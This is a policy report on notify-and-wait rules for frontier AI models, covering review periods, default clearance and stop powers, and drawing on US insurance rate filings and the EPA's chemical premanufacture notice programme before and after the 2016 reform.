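# Notify-and-wait rules for frontier AI: advance notice, fixed review periods and the regulator's right to object

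## What notify-and-wait means and how it differs from registration and licensing

Under a notify-and-wait rule, a firm tells a regulator in advance what it plans to do, waits for a fixed period, and may then go ahead unless the regulator objects. Governments apply such rules to new chemicals, medical devices, company mergers and insurance prices. In June 2026 the US AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed mandatory government testing of AI models before release, and notify-and-wait became a realistic option for frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and most laws define them by the amount of computation used to train them.

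### One notice and thirty days

Under a notify-and-wait law with a 30-day review period, a developer might notify the regulator on day 0 that it intends to train a new model. It waits 30 days, hears nothing from the regulator, and starts training on day 31.

The waiting period is the time during which the developer may not act. The objection window is the time within which the regulator must object if it wants to stop the activity or impose conditions on it. Here they are the same 30 days, but they can differ. In Illinois, the insurance commissioner has 90 days to disapprove a new rate for one class of group insurance, according to *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), a state-by-state chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The chart lists no separate waiting period before the insurer may charge that rate.

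The default outcome is what the law provides if the regulator has not responded by the end of the review period. In the example, the developer may then proceed, which is passive clearance. Under affirmative clearance, the activity stays barred until the regulator makes a decision, so the developer would still be waiting on day 31 and on day 60.

Now suppose the regulator asks on day 12 how the developer will protect the finished model from theft, and the answer takes eight days. If the law allows a clock stop (a pause in the review period, usually while the regulator waits for more information), the remaining 18 days resume after day 20. The review period ends on day 38 and the developer starts on day 39.

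If the regulator instead objects on day 25, what happens next depends on its stop power, meaning its legal ability to block, delay or impose conditions on the activity, by its own order or through a court. A regulator without stop power can publish its objection or raise it privately with the chief executive, but the developer may still start on day 31.

### From registration to a licence

Registration is the least demanding of the three approaches, and licensing is the most demanding. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes registration as giving the government information about an activity, a company or an asset, often by filing a form and paying a fee. The regulator does not have to approve anything. Licensing bars the activity until the regulator grants permission. In one of the paper's examples, a vaccine maker sends the Food and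 Drug Administration (FDA) its clinical studies, manufacturing details and draft labels, then waits for an extensive review and in some cases a factory inspection.

Between registration after the fact and a licence there are three stopping points: advance notice with no wait, a wait without stop power, and a wait with stop power. Insurance pricing is a dull subject, but it is useful here because US states use nearly the whole scale for a single kind of filing, a change in rates. New Hampshire alone covers most of it. According to the August 2025 entries in NAIC's chart:

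- Insurers of large commercial risks file nothing.
- Other commercial insurers in a competitive market charge the new rate first and file afterwards, for information only.
- Insurers of households and drivers in a competitive market file 30 days before they use the rate.
- The same insurers in an uncompetitive market need approval, but 30 days of silence (the state can add another 30) counts as approval.
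- Workers' compensation rates need approval, and the chart lists no number of days after which silence would supply it.

Unlike New Hampshire, Connecticut has a step that requires advance notice but no wait. A change of up to 6% in a personal insurance rate can take effect there on the day of filing. The insurance industry calls approval by silence a "deemer", and IRMI's glossary entry *deemer period* defines the term as the time after which a filing that nobody has disapproved is "deemed approved".

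New Hampshire applies two rules to the same household insurance policy, depending on whether the market is competitive. So a law need not give an industry one fixed place on the scale, and it can move a firm along the scale when the facts change.

Writers on frontier AI have proposed both registration and licensing. *AI Model Registries* (2024) argues for a register of models without a licensing requirement. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the regulator approve a plan for safe and secure training before training starts, then draw up the conditions for deployment while the model trains. The developer must meet those conditions before deploying the model.

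A procedure's name is a poor guide to how it works, and one that a statute calls a notification can still operate as a licence. The US Administrative Procedure Act counts a "registration" as a kind of licence, as the Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2015) points out. Guha and colleagues note that pesticide "registration" at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is an approval that depends on a detailed weighing of costs and benefits.

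### Whether the regulator can stop the activity, and what silence means

Two questions cut through the labels. Can the regulator stop the activity? And what happens if it does nothing? Crossing them gives four combinations.

| | Silence permits (passive clearance) | Silence bars (affirmative clearance) |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator has stop power** | New Hampshire household and motor insurance rates in an uncompetitive market | New Hampshire workers' compensation rates |
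| **Regulator has no stop power** | No clear example in force; OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would work this way | No clear example in force |

OpenAI's proposal would require that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, evaluate a model before its release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) interprets the proposal to mean that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline.

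The bottom right cell is probably empty because requiring affirmative clearance tends to give the regulator stop power even where the statute withholds it. If OpenAI's proposal had no deadline, for example, a developer would have to wait for an evaluation that CAISI had no duty to finish, and CAISI could block a model by never completing the evaluation.

Some laws use both defaults. In the District of Columbia, a change of 10% or less in a medical malpractice rate takes effect after 60 days without a response from the commissioner. For larger changes, the commissioner must hold a hearing and issue an order within 90 days. The default can also change over time. US chemical law began with passive clearance in 1976 and switched to affirmative clearance in 2016, under the same agency.

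### The other design choices

The trigger is the event that obliges a firm to file. A US firm must send the EPA a premanufacture notice (PMN) at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. A device maker must send the FDA a 510(k) notification at least 90 days before it markets many kinds of medical device. For AI, the usual proposed trigger is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a duty applies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) instead proposes a trigger based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

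The trigger also determines how many notices the regulator receives. Guha and colleagues counted over 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, while Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier. A 30-day review period is plausible if the rule covers only those firms, but it would be absurd for every model on Hugging Face.

Review periods in NAIC's chart run from 15 days for title insurance in Maryland to 90 days for motor insurance in Michigan, where the director may shorten the wait case by case. Under passive clearance, the review period is all the time the regulator has, while under affirmative clearance it is closer to a target unless somebody can enforce it.

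A short review period can become a long one if the regulator can extend it or stop the clock. If the regulator may ask questions indefinitely, and each question stops the clock, a developer facing a 30-day review has little idea when it will end. An outer limit helps, such as the 180-day limit that backs up California's 60-day period for many insurance rates. After 180 days, a rate takes effect unless the commissioner has disapproved it following a hearing or the circumstances are extraordinary.

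A notice can contain anything from a name and a date to a full technical file. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) separates what a developer might publish before a training run from what it might show only to trusted parties such as its home government. Much of the information shown only to trusted parties would be confidential business information (CBI), which is commercial or technical information that a firm gives a regulator on the understanding that it will not be published.

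A law must also settle whether the regulator has to show danger or the firm has to show safety. The 510(k) test is substantial equivalence, which asks whether a new device is as safe and effective as one already legally sold, known as the predicate. For AI, the more common proposal is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is harder to make because the developer cannot rest it on a comparison with an earlier model.

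Penalties for starting early are easy to write but also easy to leave unenforced. US law requires the sponsors of clinical trials to report results to a federal database, and the fines for lateness can reach thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of trials in which almost 55% broke the reporting rules, while officials avoided punishing anyone. Florida has a neater remedy for motor insurance. An insurer may file 60 days before using a rate, or use the rate first and file within 30 days, but in the second case it must return the extra premium if the rate proves excessive. This remedy works because the money can be returned, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a model cannot be recalled once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

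### How a frontier model is made and released

A rule could require notice at any of the several stages a frontier model goes through, whereas a chemical or a medical device has a fairly obvious moment when it first goes on sale.

Development begins with planning, when the developer chooses a design, gathers data and secures computer chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the resources for a leading system built from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. There is no system to test yet, so a notice at this stage can contain a plan, a forecast and a description of security measures.

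The next stage is pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. When it makes errors, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network. The resulting model is broadly capable but still rough to use.

Developers then refine the model in post-training, and reinforcement learning is an increasingly important part of this stage. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When lawmakers first turned to compute thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99% of the computation. By July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20%, and many expected the share to grow. In this report, a training run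 is any computation that produces or substantially changes a model, including later reinforcement learning. One model can therefore go through several training runs, and a law that requires notice of "the" training run has to specify which one.

Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model before or without public release. Staff may use it to write code or help with research on its successor. Anderljung and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that companies test models on a small scale and use them internally before wide release, which blurs the line between development and deployment. They also noted that some models may never go on general sale. Harm can occur this early too, and *AI Model Registries* lists theft of the weights and loss of control during testing as examples. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines whether the European Union's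 AI Act covers this stage, a question it treats as pressing because of the prospect of models automating AI research.

Release is the last stage, apart from later updates. The developer may keep the weights private and offer access through an app or a paid service, or it may publish the weights. Current US practice concentrates on this stage. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that by June 2026 five developers had agreements with CAISI for evaluations before public release.

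If developers must give notice before pre-training, the regulator can prevent the most harm but knows the least about the model. If they give notice before release, the regulator can examine a finished model, but by then the developer has paid for training, staff may have used the model for months, and a thief could already have copied it.

### The middle path and its critics

The case against going straight to licensing is largely about institutions. Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), a policy brief that draws on Guha and colleagues' article, warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency, eligibility criteria and standards for testing before release, all of which would take months if not years to establish. Licensing could also raise costs for smaller developers and leave the market to a few rich ones. Under a notify-and-wait rule with passive clearance, the regulator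 has less to do, because it must identify worrying filings and object in time rather than certify every model as safe. The developer also has a date to plan around, at least where the law limits the regulator's power to pause the review period.

Notify-and-wait gives the regulator more leverage than registration does, because the regulator gets its information while the developer is still waiting to launch. Busy companies tend to answer questions they might otherwise ignore for a year when the launch depends on the answers.

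The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, offers some support for a design between registration and licensing. It favours light, general permits where effects are small and similar from case to case, or where the agency wants to keep barriers to entry low, and case-by-case permits where effects are large and variable and the agency needs detail. When those factors conflict, it suggests a hybrid. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, because its effects are potentially large and poorly understood, and the US government wants to encourage the industry.

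Under notify-and-wait, a regulator still needs grounds to object to a filing, and Guha and colleagues stress that machine-learning research has no agreed way to quantify catastrophic risk. The lighter procedure lets the regulator avoid that problem for most filings, but not for difficult ones.

Critics object to the design for opposite reasons. Some expect regulators to let releases through without reviewing them. If the regulator has not objected by day 31, the developer may proceed, whether experts read the notice and were satisfied or nobody read it at all. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's proposal, whose requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with releases. Giving the regulator the power to stop a release would not solve the problem, since a regulator that has not read the notice has no reason to object. The historical cases can test this concern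 by showing how often regulators objected and whether they had the evidence to know when they should.

Others expect notify-and-wait to work as a licence in practice. A regulator that can stop a firm from proceeding, and has broad power to pause the review period, can make the firm wait until it agrees to conditions, without ever issuing a refusal that a court could review. This fear carries political weight in Washington. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators, and according to a Hoover Institution paper, the order expressly rules out being read as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The relevant evidence from older regimes is the difference between the statutory review period and how long firms actually waited.

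## US chemical notices from 1976 to 2016, when silence meant permission

Section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which President Ford signed in October 1976, created the premanufacture notice. The EPA received about 40,000 of these notices before June 2016, when Congress began to require a decision on every one. The record shows how the agency used a fixed review period, how often it objected and what it knew when it did not object.

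*Three Years After* (McLean 2020) traces the law to a 1971 report from the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president. The council complained that pollution laws dealt with a substance only after the damage was visible. In 1976 a Senate committee added that controls cost more once production has begun, and wanted the government to examine chemicals before anyone made them.

### Ninety days, then permission by default

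Until 2016, the EPA could extend the 90-day review period for good cause by up to 90 more days in total, under the earlier wording preserved in the U.S. Code's *Manufacturing and processing notices*. It had to publish its reasons, and the firm could challenge the extension in court. If the EPA had not acted by the end of the period, the firm could start. For an ordinary new chemical, the EPA did not have to explain why it had not acted.

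A notice covered the chemical's identity, how the firm would make it, the expected volume and uses, and the likely exposure of workers and the environment. The firm also had to submit any test data in its "possession or control" and describe other data that it knew about or could reasonably find. A firm that had never tested its chemical could still file a complete notice.

Congress asked for so little because testing was expensive and the Act's stated policy was not to "impede unduly or create unnecessary economic barriers to technological innovation". *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and some took more than a year. Many new chemicals earn too little to justify such testing, or never reach the market. GAO's *Assessment of New Chemical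 Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1984) found that firms had begun making only 37% of the chemicals they had notified the EPA about by September 1983.

The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, called the American approach an oddity because virtually every other developed country required a minimum set of data. The Toxic Substances Control Act did not require one, and it also prevented the EPA from demanding a standard set of tests with every notice.

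Most notices contained no health data, though the EPA's figures differ on how many did. The agency's *The Premanufacture Notification (PMN) Review Process*, a guide for firms from about 1996, reports that 54% of the roughly 5,500 notices filed between 1979 and 1985 contained no test data of any kind. It says 44% included some toxicity data, though often only from tests of short-term effects, and 13% included a test for genetic damage. The EPA later told GAO that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety data. This is hard to reconcile with the guide, which also says that the amount of data had not changed much since the early 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Information Content of Premanufacture Notices*, written for Congress in 1983, found no toxicity data in more than half of the notices for chemicals with consumer uses.

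### How the EPA reviewed a notice

The EPA guide sets out the timetable for a standard notice:

- **Day 1:** Staff check that the notice is complete. If it is not, the 90 days do not begin.
- **Day 2:** Chemists check the chemical's identity and set aside polymers (large molecules built from repeating units) that meet six criteria for low risk.
- **Days 8 to 12:** A chemistry meeting, held twice a week, goes through 10 to 30 cases at a time.
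- **Days 9 to 13:** A second team predicts toxicity from the chemical's structure.
- **Days 15 to 19:** The "Focus" meeting weighs the predicted toxicity against the expected exposure, and either drops the case or picks it out for more work or controls.
- **Days 15 to 65:** Specialists carry out a detailed "standard review" of the cases that need one.
- **Days 79 to 82:** Division directors decide whether to drop a remaining case or regulate the chemical.

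When the EPA "dropped" a case, it stopped reviewing it but usually did not tell the firm, which still had to wait the full 90 days. The maker of a harmless polymer could therefore spend 88 days waiting after the review had finished. The EPA dropped about 80% of cases before 2016, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

EPA chemists looked at every notice, including those the agency let pass without objection. By GAO's figures, the EPA had about 200 full-time staff on new chemicals in fiscal 1983 and received 1,301 notices, or about eight weeks of staff time for each. The weakness in the review was the content of the notices.

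To fill the gaps, the EPA used structure-activity analysis, which compares each new chemical with similar ones that have already been tested, called analogues. If a new dye shares the part of its structure that makes an older dye carcinogenic, the reviewer assumes that it may cause cancer too. The method is cheap and can be done within 90 days, but it depends on having a suitable analogue. GAO reported that the predictions were least dependable for general health effects.

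In 1993 the EPA and the European Union compared the EPA's predictions with test results that European law required firms to submit. Accuracy varied by property. The EPA's methods were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly in the environment but worse at identifying those that break down readily. A 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries, which GAO also describes, found that predictions for polymers were highly accurate for toxicity to rainbow trout but wrong in about a quarter of cases for the growth of algae.

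EPA officials told GAO that their models would more often flag a safe chemical than pass a dangerous one. They based this on limited studies and acknowledged that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use. The checks support using the method to sort notices. They give much less support to the idea that a chemical the EPA dropped from review was safe, particularly when it came to slow effects on human health.

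### What the EPA had to show before it could object

Under section 5(e), the EPA could limit or prohibit a chemical while it waited for better data, but it first had to find that it lacked the information for a reasoned evaluation. It also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that firms would make it in substantial quantities, with substantial human exposure or release into the environment.

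Section 5(f) applied when the EPA had a reasonable basis to conclude that a chemical "presents or will present" an unreasonable risk before an ordinary rule could deal with it. The EPA then had to act before the review period ended. It could restrict the chemical through a proposed rule that took effect on publication, or seek a ban by order or through a court. GAO lists only four chemicals that the EPA restricted by such rules, all in 1984. They were ingredients of metalworking fluids, and the rules forbade mixing them with nitrites because the mixture produced a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

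The EPA had limited power to issue orders. Under the U.S. Code, it had to propose an order at least 45 days before the review period ended. If the firm filed objections within 30 days, the order did not take effect, and the EPA had to ask a federal court for an injunction unless the objections had changed its mind. In a 90-day review, the last day for proposing an order was therefore day 45, but the EPA's timetable put the directors' decision more than a month later. If the EPA followed that timetable, it had to extend the review, get the firm's cooperation or go to court.

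The EPA also could not order tests under section 5, though it could keep a chemical restricted until the firm chose to supply the data. To compel testing, it had to write a separate rule under section 4, which again required a finding of possible risk or of substantial production and exposure. For a chemical with modest expected sales, the EPA therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could require tests.

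Reviewers usually dealt with this problem by looking at analogues, or chemicals with similar structures, and this shaped what the EPA stopped. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Actions Taken by the Environmental Protection Agency as a Result of Reviewing Premanufacture Notices*, from the same 1983 study, describes nine chemicals that formal EPA action kept off the market. Six were phthalates, which were under suspicion because a government test had just found that some of them caused cancer. Two more were dyes based on benzidine, which doctors had long associated with cancer in humans. Reviewers could object fairly easily to a chemical related to a known hazard, but they had much less evidence for objecting to one from an untested family, even though the uncertainty was greater.

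A chemical became harder to regulate once production began, because it then joined the EPA's inventory as an "existing" chemical. The EPA could no longer restrict it merely because data were missing. As GAO told Congress in 2009, the EPA had to demonstrate certain risks before it could make companies test such chemicals further. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already in commerce when reviews began in 1979. The EPA's best chance to ask for evidence was the 90 days before manufacture, though it could not require companies to provide it.

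The review period was also too short for some of the tests needed, even when fully extended to 180 days. The EPA worked around this by pausing reviews, which required the firm's consent. In about 300 cases up to 2004, firms agreed to a pause and ran tests, according to EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*. A fixed review period for AI models would raise the same questions of which tests fit within it and who can pause the review for those that don't.

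### How often the EPA acted

The EPA rarely pursued a dispute with a firm to the end. More often it negotiated a consent order, in which the firm accepted conditions such as protective equipment for workers, or testing once production reached a set volume. It could also issue a significant new use rule, which let the original use go ahead but required another 90-day notice before anyone made the chemical for certain other uses. Many firms withdrew their notices when they learned the EPA was about to act.

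The table compares counts up to September 2004, from the archived tables of EPA's *Summary of Accomplishments*, with the final counts from EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| | To September 2004 | To June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Premanufacture notices filed | 32,559 | 40,151 |
| Consent orders under section 5(e) | 1,280 | 1,729 |
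| New-use rules without a consent order | 570 | 1,557 |
| Notices withdrawn in the face of action | 1,662 | 2,082 |
| These three outcomes as a share of notices | 11% | 13% |

The EPA was intervening more often by the end of the period, under the same statute, though the totals don't show it. By GAO's count, about 94% of the chemicals the EPA had reviewed in roughly the first four years went ahead without controls. Between the two dates in the table, the three kinds of action came to about 24% of the notices filed. New-use rules account for more than half of that, and some of them may concern older notices, so the true rise is probably smaller.

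A withdrawal does not prove that a chemical was dangerous. An EPA official told GAO that firms often withdrew because they doubted that sales would cover the cost of testing. In the early 1980s one company withdrew after hearing that the EPA was preparing to use section 5(f), saying it did not want to be the first target. The request for data had much the same effect as a refusal, and no court had to review it.

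There is also no correct rate of objection to compare these figures with. When the EPA had acted on 4.4% of notices, the Office of Technology Assessment observed that people could find this rate too high or too low, depending on how many chemicals they thought were hazardous.

### Efficient screening or untested chemicals

Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, in *New Chemicals Under New TSCA* (2018), give the most detailed defence of the old system. They work at a law firm that helps companies get chemicals to market, and one of them used to direct the EPA office in charge of the programme. In their experience, the EPA missed its deadline by mistake only a few times, and firms went on to make about half of the chemicals they notified it about. They argue that new chemicals often replace older, dirtier ones, so a slow review can leave the worse product on sale. Many in Congress took a similar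 view. The House passed a version of the 2016 reform that left section 5 unchanged, and Senator James Inhofe said the new chemicals programme was widely seen as one of the old law's major strengths.

The early negotiations support part of this defence. In one case the EPA worried that a chemical for home hobbyists might pass through the skin, and the maker agreed, without an order or a lawsuit, to put a label on the bottle telling users to wear rubber gloves. The EPA had reached 54 broadly similar informal outcomes by mid-1982, compared with a dozen formal orders by 1983. A firm had good reason to cooperate while its launch was near and the EPA could still delay it.

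Critics reply that a fast review is not worth much when the notice contains little information. GAO concluded in 2005 that the reviews gave only "limited assurance" that the EPA would identify risks before a chemical entered commerce. Even a sound review covered only the plan in the notice. Unless the EPA had written a new-use rule, the firm or its competitors could later make far more of the chemical or sell it for a different purpose without filing another notice. In 1984 GAO had already urged the EPA to track such changes. It also found that in fiscal 1982 the EPA had carried out only 33 of its 318 planned inspections for new chemicals.

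The critics have the stronger argument about evidence, though they cannot show how many harmful chemicals got through, because the EPA did not systematically track those it had dropped from review. Defenders can cite one follow-up. Bergeson and colleagues report that in 2004 the chair of an EPA advisory group judged the review "robust" after the group compared notices filed in 1999 and 2000 with companies' later reports of substantial risk. But a company had to send such a report only if it came across evidence of harm, and there is very little such evidence when nobody tests the chemical.

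## US chemical notices since 2016, when EPA must decide first

On 22 June 2016 the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act reversed the default outcome for new chemicals, so a firm can no longer start production just because the review period has ended. The firm still files its premanufacture notice at least 90 days before production, and the EPA can still extend the review by up to 90 days for good cause. But section 5 now lets the firm start only after the EPA has reviewed the notice, made one of five determinations and taken the action that the determination requires.

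The notice itself hardly changed, and Congress again chose not to require a minimum set of tests.

### The five determinations

| What the EPA finds | What the EPA must do | What the firm may do |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Limit or ban it, by an order or by a proposed rule that takes effect on publication | Make it only within those limits, if at all |
| The chemical may present an unreasonable risk, and there is too little information to evaluate it properly | Issue an order that limits or prohibits it as far as necessary to protect against unreasonable risk | Start only in compliance with the order |
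| There is too little information for a reasoned evaluation | Issue the same kind of order | Start only in compliance with the order |
| Firms will make the chemical in substantial quantities, with substantial release or human exposure | Issue the same kind of order | Start only in compliance with the order |
| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | Publish a statement of the finding | Start at once, even if part of the 90 days remains |

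The EPA can now restrict a chemical solely because information about it is missing, since the 2016 Act joined the conditions for restriction with "or". Before then, the agency also had to find possible risk, or substantial production and exposure. A restriction order can let production begin under limits while the firm gathers the data.

Congress also ended firms' power to block an order by filing objections, although the EPA must still issue the order at least 45 days before the review period ends.

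The EPA must also look beyond the firm's own plan to "known, intended, and reasonably foreseen" circumstances, according to *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) by Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that represents chemical companies. The EPA must ignore costs when it judges the risk. Within 90 days of restricting a chemical, it must either begin a new-use rule covering anything outside the restrictions or publish its reasons for not doing so. These changes address the old complaint about riskier uses that emerged after review, but they also give reviewers more to do in the same 90-day review period.

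### What happens when the EPA misses the deadline

If a firm files on 1 March and the EPA has neither decided nor extended the review by 30 May, it must refund the firm's fee, unless it certifies that the firm withheld required information or unduly delayed the review. The EPA must still make a determination, and the firm may not start in the meantime.

The refund is a weak penalty. It takes money from the programme that has fallen behind and does little for a manufacturer with an idle plant. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, says producers commit hundreds of millions of dollars to plants and supply contracts assuming that the EPA will decide on time.

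The EPA often gets an applicant's permission to go beyond 180 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*, so many reviews that run longer are not legally late. Firms used to request these suspensions informally and repeatedly, 15 days at a time. EPA (2024) raised the limit for an informal request to 30 days in a December 2024 rule to reduce repeat requests.

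The firm can refuse to consent to a delay, but the EPA can then issue an order based on whatever information it has, and missing information is a ground for restriction. A firm that expects one more study to satisfy the reviewers therefore has good reason to wait.

### Exemptions, where silence used to permit

Firms can avoid the full review if they make small amounts of a chemical. The low-volume exemption covers production of up to 10,000 kg a year, and a related exemption covers chemicals with low release and low exposure. Both have a 30-day review period. A low-volume exemption covers only the firm that applied for it, so a competitor has to file its own notice. By EPA's count, exemption applications make up more than half of what the programme receives each year.

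Congress did not extend the new default to these exemptions, so after 2016 a firm could still begin production once 30 days had passed, unless the EPA had denied its application. The December 2024 rule changed this. Since 17 January 2025 a firm has needed the EPA's approval before it starts production under either exemption, even if 30 days have passed. As of August 2025, the EPA's guide for firms, *Status of Pre-Manufacture Notices reviewed under Section 5*, still gave the old instruction to wait until day 30.

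The rule also excluded PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, a large family of fluorine compounds) and certain chemicals that persist in the environment, build up in living things and are toxic. New PFAS must now go through the full 90-day review. Because the EPA made these changes by regulation, a later administration could undo them without asking Congress.

A backlog had built up even while companies could start production if the EPA did not respond. On 1 November 2024 the EPA had 136 exemption applications under review, although only about 16 arrived each month over the following half-year. If every review had ended within 30 days, the queue should have been close to 16.

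Suspensions are the most likely reason. To get what the EPA guide calls a "conditional grant", an applicant must suspend its application, propose tighter controls and amend its paperwork. An applicant could rely on the EPA's silence, but not once the EPA had asked it to suspend the review.

### The backlog since 2016

The EPA restarted the 90-day review period from 22 June 2016 for notices already under review when the Act took effect. These notices were therefore all due on 20 September, unless the EPA extended or suspended the review. Including new notices, the EPA had 493 to deal with by the end of September and had completed 35.

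The EPA overstates the change when it says the 2016 amendments increased its workload about fivefold. Its estimate reflects a rise in formal determinations from about 20% of submissions to all of them, but EPA chemists already looked at every notice before 2016, and the number of notices has since fallen by more than half.

The table uses EPA's figures for fiscal years, which end on 30 September. "Completed" includes notices that firms withdrew. The percentages and pending totals are calculated from those figures, and the last pending total matches EPA's own count.

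| Fiscal year | Notices received | Reviews completed | Pending at end | "Not likely" findings, share of completed | Exemptions denied, share of completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 423 | 16% | 19% |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 574 | 16% | 2% |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 374 | 66% | 0% |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 249 | 55% | 1% |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 302 | 43% | 15% |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 384 | 23% | 39% |
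| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 439 | 14% | 23% |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 415 | 19% | 8% |
| 2025, to 1 July | 125 | 104 | 436 | 24% | 11% |

These tables count cases but don't show how long each one took, so auditors provide better evidence on time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines since 2016. For premanufacture reviews completed from 2017 to 2022, it typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time. Bergeson & Campbell's summary of the audit reported that there were 1,163 reviews and that between 53% and 90% of them took 181 days or more, a range that presumably reflects different years. Most reviews therefore ran past the statutory maximum even with the full extension, though an agreed suspension would excuse some of them.

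More recent figures come largely from industry. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counted 453 notices under review on 28 May 2026. Of these, 416 (92%) were past 90 days and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. These figures don't show what share of all notices the EPA decides on time, because they cover only pending cases, and slow cases accumulate in a queue while quick ones leave it. The council has reason to stress delay, but it also credits the EPA with recent improvements in median review time.

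Law firms have found other signs of progress, but the evidence is weak. Bergeson & Campbell reported that the EPA took less than six months on average to decide 18 notices received in fiscal 2025, compared with several years across all cases. But that average includes only notices received and decided in the same fiscal year, so none could have taken more than twelve months, and slower cases still under review were not counted. The firm also found that completed reviews fell from 165 in fiscal 2024 to 135 in fiscal 2025. Its 2024 total is lower than the EPA's 216, probably because the EPA includes withdrawals.

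At its pace in the first nine months of fiscal 2025, the EPA would need about three years to clear its pending notices, even if it received no new ones.

### How the findings changed under the same statute

The share of reviews that ended in a "not likely" finding rose from 16% in fiscal 2018 to 66% in 2019, then fell to 14% by 2023. As that share fell, exemption denials rose from none in 2019 to 39% in 2022. Swings this large in both procedures suggest that the EPA changed how it applied the law, though the mix of chemicals may also have changed somewhat.

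National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports the industry's interpretation from Richard Engler, a chemist at Bergeson & Campbell who defends the pre-2016 system. He told the committee that the terms "may present unreasonable risk" and "reasonably foreseen" were ambiguous. He said the EPA had used them to find that the vast majority of new chemicals may be dangerous, including some biodegradable ones that would qualify for the agency's own list of safer ingredients. The EPA can also issue a new-use rule alongside a "not likely" finding, so there were some controls even in the permissive years.

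Since 2016 the EPA has rarely refused a chemical outright, and its power has come mainly from the conditions it sets and the time it takes. Of the 2,299 reviews it had completed by July 2025, about 44% ended with restrictions and 21% with a withdrawal. Only 23 ended with an order barring firms from selling the chemical, either permanently or until they produced more data. In March 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck down nine of the ten such orders the EPA had issued that fiscal year, which leaves 14 in nine years.

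### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the EPA concentrated on low-volume exemptions. It announced that it had used "existing resources" to give preliminary decisions on applications that had waited many months. An EPA official told Bloomberg Law that the backlog had grown because the agency had stopped distinguishing these restricted applications from full notices.

This sped up decisions for makers of small batches, who apply for exemptions, but slowed reviews for everyone else. According to the monthly figures, the EPA completed 56 risk assessments for notices and 42 for exemption applications from January to March 2025. From April to June it completed 24 for notices and 108 for exemptions. Pending exemption applications fell from 137 to 104 over the spring, while pending notices rose slightly.

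*EPA Official Touts Controversial TSCA Reforms* (Kelleher 2026) reports that in February 2026 Douglas Troutman, the new head of the EPA's chemicals office, blamed the previous administration for letting the backlog grow steadily over four years. EPA figures show that pending notices did rise from 249 to 439 between fiscal 2021 and 2023, but fell slightly in 2024. The industry's count for May 2026 is higher than any year-end figure since 2018.

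The improvement in exemptions was also limited. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the EPA was still exceeding both the 90-day and the 30-day review periods, and that the backlog of all section 5 submissions had fallen only from 584 in January to 571 on 1 June 2026. The agency got some help when it reorganised its research office. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) cites the inspector general's account that some research staff had moved to the chemicals office to work on backlogged assessments.

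Congress considered changing section 5 in 2026 but put it off. A House committee published a discussion draft in January that would narrow the review to the uses named in the notice, make orders under section 5(e) optional and limit voluntary suspensions. According to Bergeson & Campbell's summary, the draft would address lateness mainly by requiring the EPA administrator to personally issue a statement for every late review. The summary lists no right for a firm to begin production when the EPA is late, so the firm would apparently have to keep waiting.

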